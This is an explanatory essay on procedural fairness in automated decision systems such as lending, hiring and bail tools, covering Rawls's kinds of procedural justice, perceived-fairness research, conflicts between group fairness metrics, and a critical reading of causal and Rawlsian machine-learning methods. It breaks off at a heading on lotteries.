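# Procedural justice in automated decisions: what makes the process fair

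## Fair procedures and fair outcomes

Procedural fairness is the fairness of how someone makes a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the decision itself. The idea is familiar from law, where even a guilty defendant can complain of a rigged trial. It also applies to automated decision systems, which are software, often a trained statistical model, that makes or shapes decisions about people. Lenders use these systems to choose borrowers, employers to sort job applications, courts to help set bail, and public agencies to screen benefit claims. Most research on whether these systems are fair compares their results across groups, for instance by counting how many men and how many women got loans. Procedural fairness concerns what information the system used and how it weighed that information, who chose the rules, and whether a rejected applicant can find out why and object.

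### From features to a decision

A lender that wants to automate its decisions starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, which are single pieces of information such as income or existing debt, and shows whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training program adjusts the numerical weights in a model until the model's outputs fit those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new applicant, the model turns the features into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repayment. The lender picks a threshold, say 0.7, and approves everyone who scores above it. In other settings, the score goes to a person, such as a judge, who may or may not follow it.

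The score is an estimate about a class of people. In the model in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), the procedure cannot distinguish between people with the same features. If the score is accurate, a 0.7 means that 7 in 10 people with those features will repay, but the other three get the same score. So even an accurate score leaves many mistakes about individuals, and much of the argument over fairness is about who bears them.

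Some of the decisions that matter most are made before anyone applies. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes an American health tool that scored roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how sick the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care and so tend to spend less on it, which made them look healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in 2019, found that Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool picked for extra care, and that correcting the bias would raise the figure to 46.5%. The problem was the choice to predict costs, which the model may have done well. The process therefore has to include making the policy as well as running the software, and *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defines it the same way.

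### Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice

Much of the vocabulary for discussing fair procedures comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, revised edition; first published 1971) classifies procedures by whether there is a standard for the right result that doesn't depend on the procedure, and whether any procedure is sure to meet that standard.

Perfect procedural justice has a standard for fair outcomes that is set before the procedure begins, and a procedure guaranteed to meet it. For example, several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, that person will cut equal slices, since any other cut leaves the cutter with the smallest. Rawls sets aside details such as whether the cutter can cut evenly and wants as much cake as possible. He thinks perfect procedural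 justice is rare, if not impossible, where much of practical interest is at stake.

Rawls uses the criminal trial as his example of imperfect procedural justice. There is a standard for the correct verdict that is independent of the procedure, because the court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence. But no set of rules always produces the correct verdict. A court can follow the law carefully, conduct the proceedings properly and still convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice and attributes the injustice to an unlucky combination of circumstances, not to anyone's fault.

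Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for judging the outcome. Suppose people make a series of fair bets, in which nobody cheats, everyone plays voluntarily, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. Any distribution of money that results is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls adds the condition that the players must actually place the bets. Almost any distribution could have resulted from fair bets, so a thief who takes the other players' money can't defend the result by saying that luck might have produced it.

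A loan decision resembles the trial if the right result is to lend to exactly those who would repay, because there is then a correct answer that the best available model will sometimes miss. If people can't agree on who ought to get credit, or on how a lender should spread its mistakes, the gambling table seems a better comparison. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and main economic and social arrangements, and it is an open question how much of the idea applies to one bank's software. A utilitarian would reject the gambling comparison. As Rawls points out, utilitarians judge every distribution by an independent standard, whether it produces the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and so they treat institutions as more or less imperfect means to that end.

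### Perceived fairness

Psychologists study when people *perceive* a process as fair. Bobocel and Gosse (2015), in *Procedural Justice*, trace the first systematic work to the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker in the early 1970s. Thibaut and Walker (1975) ran simulated legal disputes with two phases, presenting the evidence and reaching a verdict, and varied who controlled each. Participants preferred procedures that let them present their own case, and judged those procedures fairer, even when a third party alone decided the verdict. For the same reason, they preferred the American adversary trial to the European inquisitorial one, where the parties have less control over the evidence.

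Process control, or "voice", is influence over the evidence and the rules. Thibaut and Walker used "outcome control" to mean control over the verdict. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies both ideas to software. There, process control might mean letting people choose the input data or influence the algorithm's rules, and outcome control is the power to appeal or change a decision after it is made.

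The psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980) offered a longer list, of six rules by which people might judge a procedure:

- Consistency: the procedure is the same for everyone and stays the same over time.
- Bias suppression: the decision-maker's self-interest and preconceptions stay out of it.
- Accuracy: decisions rest on as much good information and informed opinion as possible.
- Correctability: there is a way to change or reverse a wrong decision.
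- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of all the people and subgroups it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits the moral values that the person judging it accepts.

Leventhal's six rules were mostly speculative, as Bobocel and Gosse note, but later evidence has tended to support them. When Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, they mentioned consistent standards and the chance to appeal, as well as two-way communication, which Leventhal had left out. Leventhal didn't expect the rules to matter equally in every situation, and an early study by Barrett-Howard and Tyler confirmed that their importance varies with the relationship between the people involved.

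Perceived fairness is different from actual fairness. A rejected applicant sees a letter and perhaps an explanation, but not how the system treated other applicants. People may therefore think a courteous process with a hidden bias is fair, or a sound process is unfair because nobody explained it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, state that they study people's perceptions of justice, not an objective definition of it. Across 45 independent samples, they found that the perceived fairness of the procedure typically affected people's reactions most when the outcome was bad for them. This gives an organisation that expects to reject many people a motive to look fair even if it isn't.

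Perceptions still matter. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues argue in *Procedure*, a study from Thibaut and Walker's own group, that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. This is a reasonable claim about legitimacy, and it can hold even if participants are sometimes wrong.

### Why fair outcomes conflict

Computer scientists mostly tried to define fairness by results instead. A group fairness metric is a statistic of decisions or errors that must be equal across groups. There are many, but a few come up constantly. In lending, demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equalized odds requires approval rates to match across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. The approval rate among defaulters is the false positive rate, the proportion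 of truly negative cases that the system marks as positive. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved loans to be repaid in each group. Calibration requires a given score, such as 0.7, to correspond to the same repayment rate in every group.

Each of these sounds like something a fair lender should do. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and 50 people in the first group would repay but only 20 in the second. The lender approves 80% of the repayers in each group, and 80% of the people it approves in each group repay.

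| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Repayers approved | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Approvals that repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Defaulters approved | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| All applicants approved | 50% | 20% |

The lender has matched the groups on two measures and ended up with false positive rates of 20% and 5%. It had no choice. In the second group it approves 16 repayers, and if these are to be 80% of approvals there is room for only four defaulters, out of a pool of 80. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write *p* for the share of a group that would repay, *V* for the share of approvals that repay and *T* for the share of repayers who get approval. Then

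false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *T*.

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. If *V* and *T* are equal across the groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the predictions are perfect and both rates are zero.

The lender could equalize the two groups' approval rates for defaulters, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. If it approved 20% of the defaulters in the second group, or 16 people, only half of its loans to that group would be repaid. If it instead cut the first group's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its loans to that group repaid, it could approve only a fifth of the group's repayers and would turn away 40 people who would have paid the money back. It also isn't obvious which group the original rates disadvantage. Defaulters in the first group are four times as likely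 to get a loan, which helps them if they wanted the money and harms them if the debt ruins them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that how to measure the gap is also a choice. This lender would pass a rule that tolerated differences of up to 20 percentage points but fail one that tolerated ratios of up to two.

This problem came to public attention through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally predictive for both groups (predictive parity). Chouldechova reanalysed the data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and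 found that both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about scores that meet three conditions. The scores are calibrated within each group, their average is the same across groups for people who are actually positive cases, and it is also the same across groups for people who are actually negative cases. Scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive cases. They can come close to meeting all three only if one of those special cases nearly holds. The theorem applies to human judges and loan officers as well as software because it doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

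*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) points out that many fairness metrics are compatible with one another, and that the impossibility theorems only limit how many can hold at once without a perfect predictor. Calling this the "impossibility of fairness", as people sometimes do, therefore overstates it.

### From results to process

Still, the conflict left designers with a choice they couldn't settle with statistics. Chouldechova had already warned that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Some researchers turned to procedure because it was hard to say what a fair outcome would be. Tang and colleagues, in *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023), draw on Rawls's pure procedural justice for this reason. Even without a separate criterion for a just result, one can ask whether the procedure was just and whether it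 was carried out impartially.

A second complaint about outcome metrics is that they depend on what a model predicts and not on how it gets there. This would be a problem even if the metrics never conflicted. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) observes that two models can have similar error rates in every group and yet rely on quite different decision processes for each. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), which examines credit decisions, concludes that a model can meet every outcome constraint its developers impose and still have a hidden procedural bias.

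The complaint about hidden reasoning seems the stronger of the two. One outcome standard could still be correct even though the metrics conflict. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that, of the proposed statistical measures, fairness requires only calibration within groups. On his view, the conflict poses no dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers his position and the criticisms of it. Green accepts the dilemma in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), but wants to reform the method of the whole field so that it can support equitable policy. Turning to process instead doesn't end the disagreement, because people also disagree about which processes are fair.

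*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) calls procedural fairness relatively understudied in machine learning, and much of the technical work covers only a small part of what Leventhal had in mind. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reduces the older ideas to a requirement that systems evaluate people on consistent, non-discriminatory criteria, which leaves out appeal and representation.

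Rawlsians hold that a process is fair when just rules govern it and people follow them, and that its results are then just, whatever they are. Others define fairness as consistency, which means treating like cases alike, and where claims are equal a lottery may be the only fair way to choose. A third view is that a system is fair if it relies only on information that is acceptable to use about a person. Some computer scientists instead require the model to weigh the same information in the same way for every group. Many lawyers and psychologists focus on how the system treats the person it makes a decision about, who should get reasons, a say and a chance to appeal. Advocates of participation want the people a system affects to help design, build or govern it. Critics of procedural accounts reply that a process is only as good as the outcomes it produces.

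## Rawls's view that a just procedure makes its results just

The most ambitious procedural view holds that a just procedure makes its results just, provided people have actually followed it. Rawls wanted to design the whole social system this way, so that its outcome would be just "whatever it happens to be", at least within a certain range. Some computer scientists have since tried to give software the same property.

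### Why Rawls wanted a pure procedure

One of Rawls's reasons was that judging outcomes directly would be impractical. People constantly change jobs, move house and sell things, and each change alters who is better off than whom. Checking whether all these changes were just would require knowing everyone's circumstances and having principles to cover them all. Nobody has to do this if the procedure settles what is just. Rawls also thought it was a mistake to demand that each transaction be just in isolation. He thought we should instead judge the arrangement of institutions, from the viewpoint of a representative person in some position within it.

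His other reason comes from his view of society as a cooperative venture under public rules. People choose what to do in light of what the rules would entitle them to, and their actions then determine what they can claim. So nobody can judge a distribution apart from the history that produced it. Rawls contrasted this with allocative justice, where someone divides a fixed stock of goods among people who didn't produce it and have no prior claims on it. In that case, it is natural to divide the goods according to need, or to aim for the most satisfaction overall.

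A procedure makes its results just only if the procedure itself is just, and Rawls used two principles to secure this. The first guarantees equal basic liberties. The second has two parts. Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever class they were born into. The difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. Suppose surgeons earn far more than cleaners. Rawls would judge the system rather than any one surgeon's salary. He would ask whether children from poor families had a real chance of becoming surgeons, and whether a system with such salaries gives the least advantaged better prospects than the alternatives would. He thought society can't rely on the procedure to produce a just distribution unless fair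 opportunity holds.

There is a good case for applying Rawls's view to automated decisions. The statistical measures of a fair outcome conflict, and people disagree about which of them matters, so there is no agreed standard for judging the results. Judging the results can also harm people who relied on the rules. An applicant might pay every bill on time for five years because the lender announced that this was what counted. If the lender then shifts its approvals to reach a target, that applicant may lose a loan the lender had promised under its published rules. A lender can let the results stand if it sets the rules in advance and considers who has had a chance to meet them and how they affect the worst-off.

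The view also explains a complaint that outcome measures miss. Rawls held that people excluded from a position by a rule are right to feel unjustly treated, even if they gain materially from the arrangement. Similarly, an applicant has a grievance if a lender marks her down for her accent, even if she would have been rejected on other grounds, and even if approval rates are the same for every group.

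### An automated decision as a small institution

In *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components*, Tang and colleagues try to turn Rawls's view into a method. They admit that Rawls was writing about something much larger, but they treat an automated decision as "a microcosm of social institutions". They apply fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle to the data generating process, which is the chain of causes that leads from a person's characteristics to the outcome that a model predicts.

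The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. An arrow from education to income means that changing a person's education, with everything else held fixed, would change their likely income. The designers then label each arrow as objectionable or neutral. An objectionable arrow can start from a variable that isn't a protected attribute. Men are taller than women on average, and Tang and colleagues treat that link as neutral. But if an employer prefers tall people for no good reason, the arrow from height to the hiring decision is objectionable.

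Earlier methods also used causal graphs, but imposed their fairness constraints while training the model. Tang and colleagues show what can go wrong with a simulation that has five variables: group membership *A*, a background variable *C*, two intermediate variables *M* and *L*, and the outcome *Y*. The arrows they regard as unfair carry influence from *A* to *Y* directly and through *M*. Write *w*(*A*→*Y*) for the weight on the arrow from *A* to *Y*, and so on. The total unfair effect is then

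*w*(*A*→*Y*) + *w*(*A*→*M*) × [*w*(*M*→*Y*) + *w*(*M*→*L*) × *w*(*L*→*Y*)].

A method that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed in 2017 sets the first term to zero and makes the bracket cancel out. Many combinations of weights satisfy this constraint. Tang and colleagues fitted the model twice under the same constraint and got two different sets of weights. The neutral arrow from *C* to *Y* had a different weight in each, and neither matched the true one. The training program had changed the weight of *C* as a side effect of removing the unfair influence, without anyone deciding that *C* should count for more or less.

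They call this disguised procedural unfairness and count it as a breach of fair equality of opportunity, which forbids arbitrary contingencies from affecting people's prospects. This stretches Rawls's meaning, since his arbitrary contingencies were things like the class a person is born into, and a shift in the weight on *C* need not correspond to anyone's class. The complaint is still reasonable without Rawls, because a bank that decides income is legitimate to consider should have a reason for how much it counts. They also use "disguised procedural unfairness" for any process that gives no assurance of working to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

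In a simple linear model, designers could train without constraints and then delete the weights on the objectionable arrows. In a neural network no particular set of weights corresponds to one arrow, so Tang and colleagues change the inputs. They train a separate small model for each variable, which predicts it from its direct causes with no fairness constraint. Then they work through the graph from causes to effects. For each input to each small model, they follow what they call the value instantiation rule:

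1. If the arrow from that input is objectionable, use a fixed value, called a reference point, in place of the person's own value.
2. If the arrow is neutral but something further upstream received a reference point, use the value that the input would then have had.
3. Otherwise, use the person's own value.

If the designers know how an objectionable mechanism should work, they can correct it directly instead of using a reference point. Otherwise, the same variable may take different values on different arrows. For example, the system could use an applicant's actual sex to predict her height but a reference point for sex to predict her pay.

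The difference principle guides the remaining step, choosing the reference points. The designers specify who the least advantaged are, and a search program looks for the reference points that give those people the highest average predicted outcome. In symbols, it chooses the assignment *f* of values to objectionable arrows that maximises E[*Ŷ*] over the least advantaged, where *Ŷ* is the prediction and a higher prediction is better for the person. The system then applies the same reference points to everyone.

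### When is a changed weight a distortion?

To try this on a smaller model, let *C* be years of relevant experience, let *A* be 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, and suppose experience is independent of group. Managers give workers with *A* = 1 an extra point, so a worker's rating is *M* = *A* + *C*. The worker's pay score is *Y* = 2*C* + *M*.

The employer learns about the extra point, bans the rating and retrains the model on experience alone. The best-fitting weight on experience rises from 2 to 3. Substituting the rating into the original formula gives *Y* = 2*C* + (*A* + *C*) = 3*C* + *A*, so an extra year of experience was already worth 3 points, 2 directly and 1 through the rating. The new weight is therefore the total effect of experience, although comparing the arrows one at a time, as Tang and colleagues do in their simulation, shows a 50% gain in a neutral arrow.

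Whether this is a distortion depends on which arrow was wrong. Suppose it was the managers' favouritism, *A*→*M*. The value instantiation rule replaces *A* with a reference point *a*, so the rating becomes *a* + *C* and the score is 3*C* + *a*, which also gives experience a weight of 3. Suppose instead that the rating should not affect pay at all, so that *M*→*Y* is the wrong arrow. The rule then replaces the rating with a reference point *m*, and the score is 2*C* + *m*. In that case the retrained model is wrong, because it still includes the effect that experience has on pay through the rating.

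| | Original score | Rating banned, model retrained | *A*→*M* objectionable | *M*→*Y* objectionable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group, 2 years | 7 | 6.5 | 6 + *a* | 4 + *m* |
| Other group, 2 years | 6 | 6.5 | 6 + *a* | 4 + *m* |
| Other group, 3 years | 9 | 9.5 | 9 + *a* | 6 + *m* |

(The retrained scores assume that the groups are the same size.) A changed weight is not enough to show unfairness, because someone first has to say which routes of influence are legitimate, and the causal graph doesn't show which ones are.

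In the example, raising *a* or *m* adds the same amount to everybody's score. If the employer gives ten bonuses to the ten highest scorers, the choice of reference point makes no difference to anyone. Raising *a* or *m* helps the least advantaged only if the employer keeps a fixed threshold and hands out more bonuses. In more complicated models, where the effect of one variable depends on another, reference points can change the ranking, but that still doesn't settle where the extra bonuses come from.

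### What the experiments found

Tang and colleagues used their simulated data to test how earlier methods treat the disadvantaged group, which made up 40% of the population. They compared an ordinary regression with three models that satisfied causal fairness constraints. At a threshold of 0.6, representing scarce resources, the group made up 43.9% of the people whom all four models rejected. At 0.3, it made up 33.3% of the people whom all four accepted. Tang and colleagues take this as a breach of the difference principle. That seems too quick, because comparing a group's share of rejections with its share of the population is close to demographic parity, which measures outcomes. Applying the difference principle would mean comparing the group's prospects under these rules with its prospects under other available rules.

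Tang and colleagues ran their main test on real data using UCI Adult, a standard collection of American census records, with 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, and a prediction that they do is treated as an approval. Tang and colleagues took women as the least advantaged group and labelled between one and four arrows as objectionable. The table gives the change in approval rates, in percentage points, compared with an unconstrained model. "Low" and "high" refer to people's actual incomes.

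| Objectionable arrows | Women, low | Men, low | Women, high | Men, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | 0 |
| Also marital status → income | +38.7 | +32.3 | +44.9 | +26.9 |
| Also marital status → work | +39.1 | +32.8 | +44.2 | +27.1 |
| Also marital status → education | +48.3 | +46.3 | +42.6 | +29.8 |

With one objectionable arrow, the best reference point for women was "male", as one might expect. With two, it was "female" and "married", meaning that women benefited most when everyone was treated as a married woman in computing the direct effects of sex and marital status on income. By contrast, an earlier method by Chiappa (2019), which computes what the prediction would have been if a woman had been a man, lowered the already very low approval rate of low-income women.

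These gains are large, but most of them come from approving more people of both sexes. In the last row, low-income women gain only two points more than low-income men. Every extra approval among low-income people is a false positive, because the model should not have predicted that they earn over $50,000. A lender using these predictions would lend to many more people who earn less than it thinks. Some would welcome the money, but others would default. The method counts them all as better off because it assumes a higher prediction is a benefit.

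In a further experiment, the system predicted who had public health coverage among Americans under 65 with incomes of at most $30,000, using 2021 census survey data from California, Florida and New York. The least advantaged were people with a disability or with difficulties in seeing, hearing or thinking. The graph, the objectionable arrows and the definition of the least advantaged were the same in all three states, but the reference points differed. For the effect of sex on income, the system treated everyone as male in California and New York and as female in Florida. For the effect of marital status on income, it treated everyone as married in California, separated in Florida and divorced in New York.

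Tang and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, since local conditions may differ. In all three states, the best reference points for employment were "with cognitive difficulty" and "without hearing difficulty", which they take as evidence of discrimination, because it suggests to them that the process is harsher on people with hearing difficulties. But the differences between the states are hard to reconcile with Rawls's idea of public rules that people can plan around. In Florida, for example, the fair procedure involves treating everyone as separated, which a resident could hardly have predicted.

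### Has an outcome standard come back in?

The reference points are whatever gives one group the best average prediction. That looks like an outcome standard, and a critic could say that the method only postpones judging the results. Tang and colleagues deny this, saying that their two requirements constrain the process and were never meant as separate tests of the predictions.

Rawls chose institutions by their expected results. His difference principle compares systems by how they affect the prospects of the least advantaged. Once a system is in place, though, nobody asks whether a particular person got the right amount. Choosing a rule for its expected effects is different from revising individual decisions until the totals look right. Designers who fix the reference points in advance and don't adjust the results afterward are doing something similar to what Rawls had in mind.

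Rawls asks how a whole scheme, including the cost of running it, affects the expectations of the people who are worst off. But the method's search for reference points is based only on the predicted outcome, so it would give the same values even if the extra loans bankrupted the lender. The method therefore reintroduces an outcome standard, and a narrower one than Rawls's own.

### Using Rawls only as a metric

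Many other machine learning papers borrow from Rawls without his procedural view, usually by turning the difference principle into a rule for training. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, compares such a rule with a utilitarian one. A model's loss on a person measures how bad its error is, and Rigobon assumes that it also measures the harm to that person. A utilitarian designer picks the model with the smallest total loss, and a "Rawlsian" designer picks the one whose largest individual loss is smallest. Suppose one model gives four people losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and another gives each of them 4. The utilitarian picks the first because its total loss is 12 rather than 16, while the Rawlsian picks the second because its largest loss is 4 rather than 9.

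Rigobon also gives a formula for the positions in between. If ℓ is a person's loss and λ is a positive number, the designer minimises

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λℓ)).

When λ is close to zero, this is nearly the average loss, and as λ grows, it approaches the largest loss. In the example, the second model scores 4 for every λ. The first scores about 3.7 when λ is 0.1, so the designer would choose it, and about 4.4 when λ is 0.2, so the designer would reject it. On several real data sets, Rigobon found that more complex models could improve both the total and the worst case, so a designer doesn't always have to trade one for the other.

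This work is useful, but it measures only the model's outcomes for people. It does not examine how the model reached its decisions or whether the rules were fair. Rigobon acknowledges that Rawls puts basic liberties and fair opportunity first, but assumes that society has already secured both.

Minimising the worst loss is a loose reading even of the difference principle. Rawls avoided calling the principle "maximin", the economists' name for the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, because he saw maximin as a rule for choosing under great uncertainty and the difference principle as a principle of justice for institutions. *Who are the least advantaged?*, a 2006 chapter on the principle, adds that Rawls meant a group and not the single worst-off person. He described the group as people with disadvantaged family origins, less fortunate natural endowments and worse luck in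 life, and suggested that in practice it might include everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. The person with the largest loss could be someone outside this group. For example, a millionaire with an odd credit history might be the hardest applicant for a bank's model to predict, and minimising the worst loss would then mean improving the model's prediction for the millionaire.

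Some researchers minimise the worst average loss across groups, which sounds closer to Rawls. Rigobon prefers the individual version, because people who don't know their place in society also wouldn't know how each group fares. Either way, a group with bad predictions isn't always the group with the fewest prospects.

*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) summarises Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity as the view that equally talented babies should have equal life prospects. The paper contrasts this with a weaker principle on which the best-qualified candidate wins. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, any child in a warrior society may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The contest satisfies the weaker principle but not Rawls's. An automated system is applied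 to candidates after their upbringing, when it is too late to provide the food and training they lacked.

As Arif Khan and colleagues explain, researchers have therefore reinterpreted the principle to mean that a system should judge people on talent and motivation and ignore qualifications that reflect unequal chances. These researchers then assume that talent and motivation are equally common in every group, which leads them to demographic parity or equalized odds. The two measures can give different results. The lender in the earlier example approved repayers at the same rate in both groups, as one part of equalized odds requires, but failed demographic parity because fewer people in the second group would repay. The disagreement is about whether the gap in repayment is itself a product of unequal chances, which can't be determined by testing the lender's decisions.

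### When there is a right answer

Pure procedural justice applies only where there is no independent standard for the right result, and many automated decisions seem to have one. For example, a defendant either will or won't commit another crime, and even a fairly built tool can predict this wrongly. Bail would then be like a criminal trial, Rawls's own example of *imperfect* procedural justice. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) sets pure procedural justice aside, but notes that philosophers also turn to it when people reasonably disagree about what a just outcome is.

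The experiments on income have the same difficulty. Tang and colleagues trained their models to predict the actual incomes of people in the census data. They could reply that they never aimed to match those incomes, because the process that produced them had objectionable parts. This is reasonable for pay, where someone may earn less than they would have under fair conditions. It is much less convincing for bail. If poverty or bad policing has made a person more likely to commit a violent crime, the danger remains, and a judge can't protect the next victim by using a reference point.

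Another reply is that the facts settle less of the decision than they seem to. A judge who knows that a defendant has a 40% chance of reoffending still has to decide whether 40% is too high. That depends on how a society weighs a crime against jailing a harmless person for a night, and there may be no standard for that weighing beyond a fair way of deciding. Sometimes the decision also helps create the fact. Arif Khan and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives an applicant with bad credit a loan at a ruinous interest rate, which makes default more likely and the terms of the next loan worse. There is no fact about whether that applicant would repay until someone sets the rate.

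The best position is probably a mixed one. Estimating a risk is an imperfect procedure and should be judged by its accuracy, while choosing what to do about the risk could be closer to a pure procedure. But in that case, most of the procedure that matters is political. It involves legislators, courts and the people who live with the results, and little of it appears in a causal graph.

### The basic structure and ideal conditions

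Rawls also limited his principles to the basic structure of society, warning that they "may not work for the rules and practices of private associations". This makes them difficult to apply to software. Michelson (2023), in *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, argues that problems such as predicting reoffending are much more specific than anything Rawls had in mind, since they involve particular injustices against particular communities. Michelson leaves open whether principles for the basic structure can justify a fairness metric at all.

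One answer is that some of this software already belongs to the basic structure. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the basic structure is made up of systems that combine people and technology, and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. Where it does, Gabriel thinks, the systems must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) argues along similar lines, using the philosopher Samuel Freeman's definition of the basic structure, which includes legal procedures and the system of trials. A risk score that courts use to set bail fits that definition well. One bank's lending model doesn't obviously fit, although a credit score that every bank relied on might. Rawls also expected his theory, "with suitable modifications", to help with other questions of justice. *Measuring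 the right thing* (2025) agrees that his ideas apply more widely, but insists that anyone who uses them must explain why they suit the case at hand, and not just cite his influence.

This answer places the software within the basic structure, but Rawls judged the major institutions "taken together as one scheme", and a rule that is right for the whole may be wrong for each part. Franke (2024) named this problem in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*. Suppose a lender's system can give Ana 3 units of benefit and Ben 10, or give each of them 4. The difference principle requires the equal option, because the worst-off person then has 4 units instead of 3. An employer's system can give Ana 10 and Ben 3, or again 4 each, and the principle again requires the equal option. Ana and Ben end up with 8 units each, but they would have had 13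 each under the two unequal options. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness*, a reply to Franke published later in 2024, accepts that applying the principle locally doesn't secure fairness across society.

Rawls's view is also limited because he was describing a well-ordered society, in which everyone acts justly. He left punishment, compensation and the correction of existing injustice to a separate branch of theory. Michelson reports that in 2020 Fazelpour and Lipton made three criticisms of this kind of idealised thinking in machine learning: it can lead researchers to neglect historical injustices, it gives too little practical guidance, and it leaves unclear who is responsible for fixing what.

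Rawls thought that ideal theory was the only basis for a systematic grasp of these more urgent problems, and one does need some idea of a fair process to recognise an unfair one. Tang and colleagues don't ignore injustice either, since their method starts with identifying where it is. But Rawls also held that the required just procedure exists only against the background of a just basic structure. If schools are unequal and employers discriminate, following the rules perfectly doesn't make a lender's results just, any more than a fair bet makes the winnings just when the players stole their stakes.

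This seems to be the most serious objection to the approach, and adjusting a model can't remove it. In the income experiment, Tang and colleagues followed earlier work and labelled the arrows from sex to income and from marital status onward as objectionable. They treated any direct influence of sex on occupation or working hours as neutral. Yet how women end up in certain jobs is a central concern of fair equality of opportunity. Labelling that arrow objectionable as well would change the prediction, but the women would still be in the same jobs. Feedback loops, in which today's decision affects tomorrow's data, are common in lending and hiring, and Tang and colleagues accept that their method can't handle them. They also accept that it may fail where there is little guidance on what is objectionable.

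### Can software treat people as free and equal?

A more radical objection is that no automated system could be fair in Rawls's sense, however well its designers chose the rules. Schultz (2026), in *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?*, starts from Rawls's idea that citizens must see one another as free and equal. Treating people as free means treating them as able to form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life, and as "self-authenticating sources of valid claims", whose claims count because they make them. Schultz argues that an algorithm can't regard anyone this way because it has no mind, and that it works by treating people as predictable. If a court denies bail because a tool gives a defendant a 75% chance of fleeing, Schultz asks in what sense the tool has treated that defendant as free. In Schultz's view, using probabilities doesn't help, because they still quantify behaviour.

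The argument about minds would also apply to tax codes and constitutions, which don't think either, yet Rawls thought both could be just. His subject was systems of public rules. Their justice depends on whether the people who adopt and run them treat others as free and equal, and people can do this well or badly with software, as they can with a printed form.

Predicting what someone will do isn't obviously disrespectful in itself. A friend can be sure that you will keep a promise and still regard you as free to break it. Judges were guessing which defendants would flee long before they had software to help. In Rawls's theory, freedom is a matter of a citizen's standing, so a citizen can be free even if others can predict what they will do next.

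Schultz considers the reply that a human could make the final decision and justify it to the person concerned. This would be enough only if the human had reasons independent of the score and those reasons treated the person as free. If the score is the whole justification, the human's role is only nominal. This part of the argument is more persuasive, and it doesn't depend on the claim about minds. It applies equally to an official who reads a number off a printed table and refuses to discuss it.

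A better Rawlsian objection starts from his view that people earn entitlements by what they do under rules they know. A rule that anyone with two years of on-time payments qualifies for a loan fits this view, but a score built from hundreds of correlations doesn't, because applicants can't tell what would earn them the loan and may lose it because of how other people with similar records behaved. A lender could partly meet this objection by using fewer features, publishing what counts, and relying on things applicants can change, though this might make its decisions less accurate. That loss will be harder to accept for someone who thinks lending decisions have a right answer independent of the rules than for someone who thinks fair rules make the answer right.

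## Treating like cases alike, and the case for lotteries

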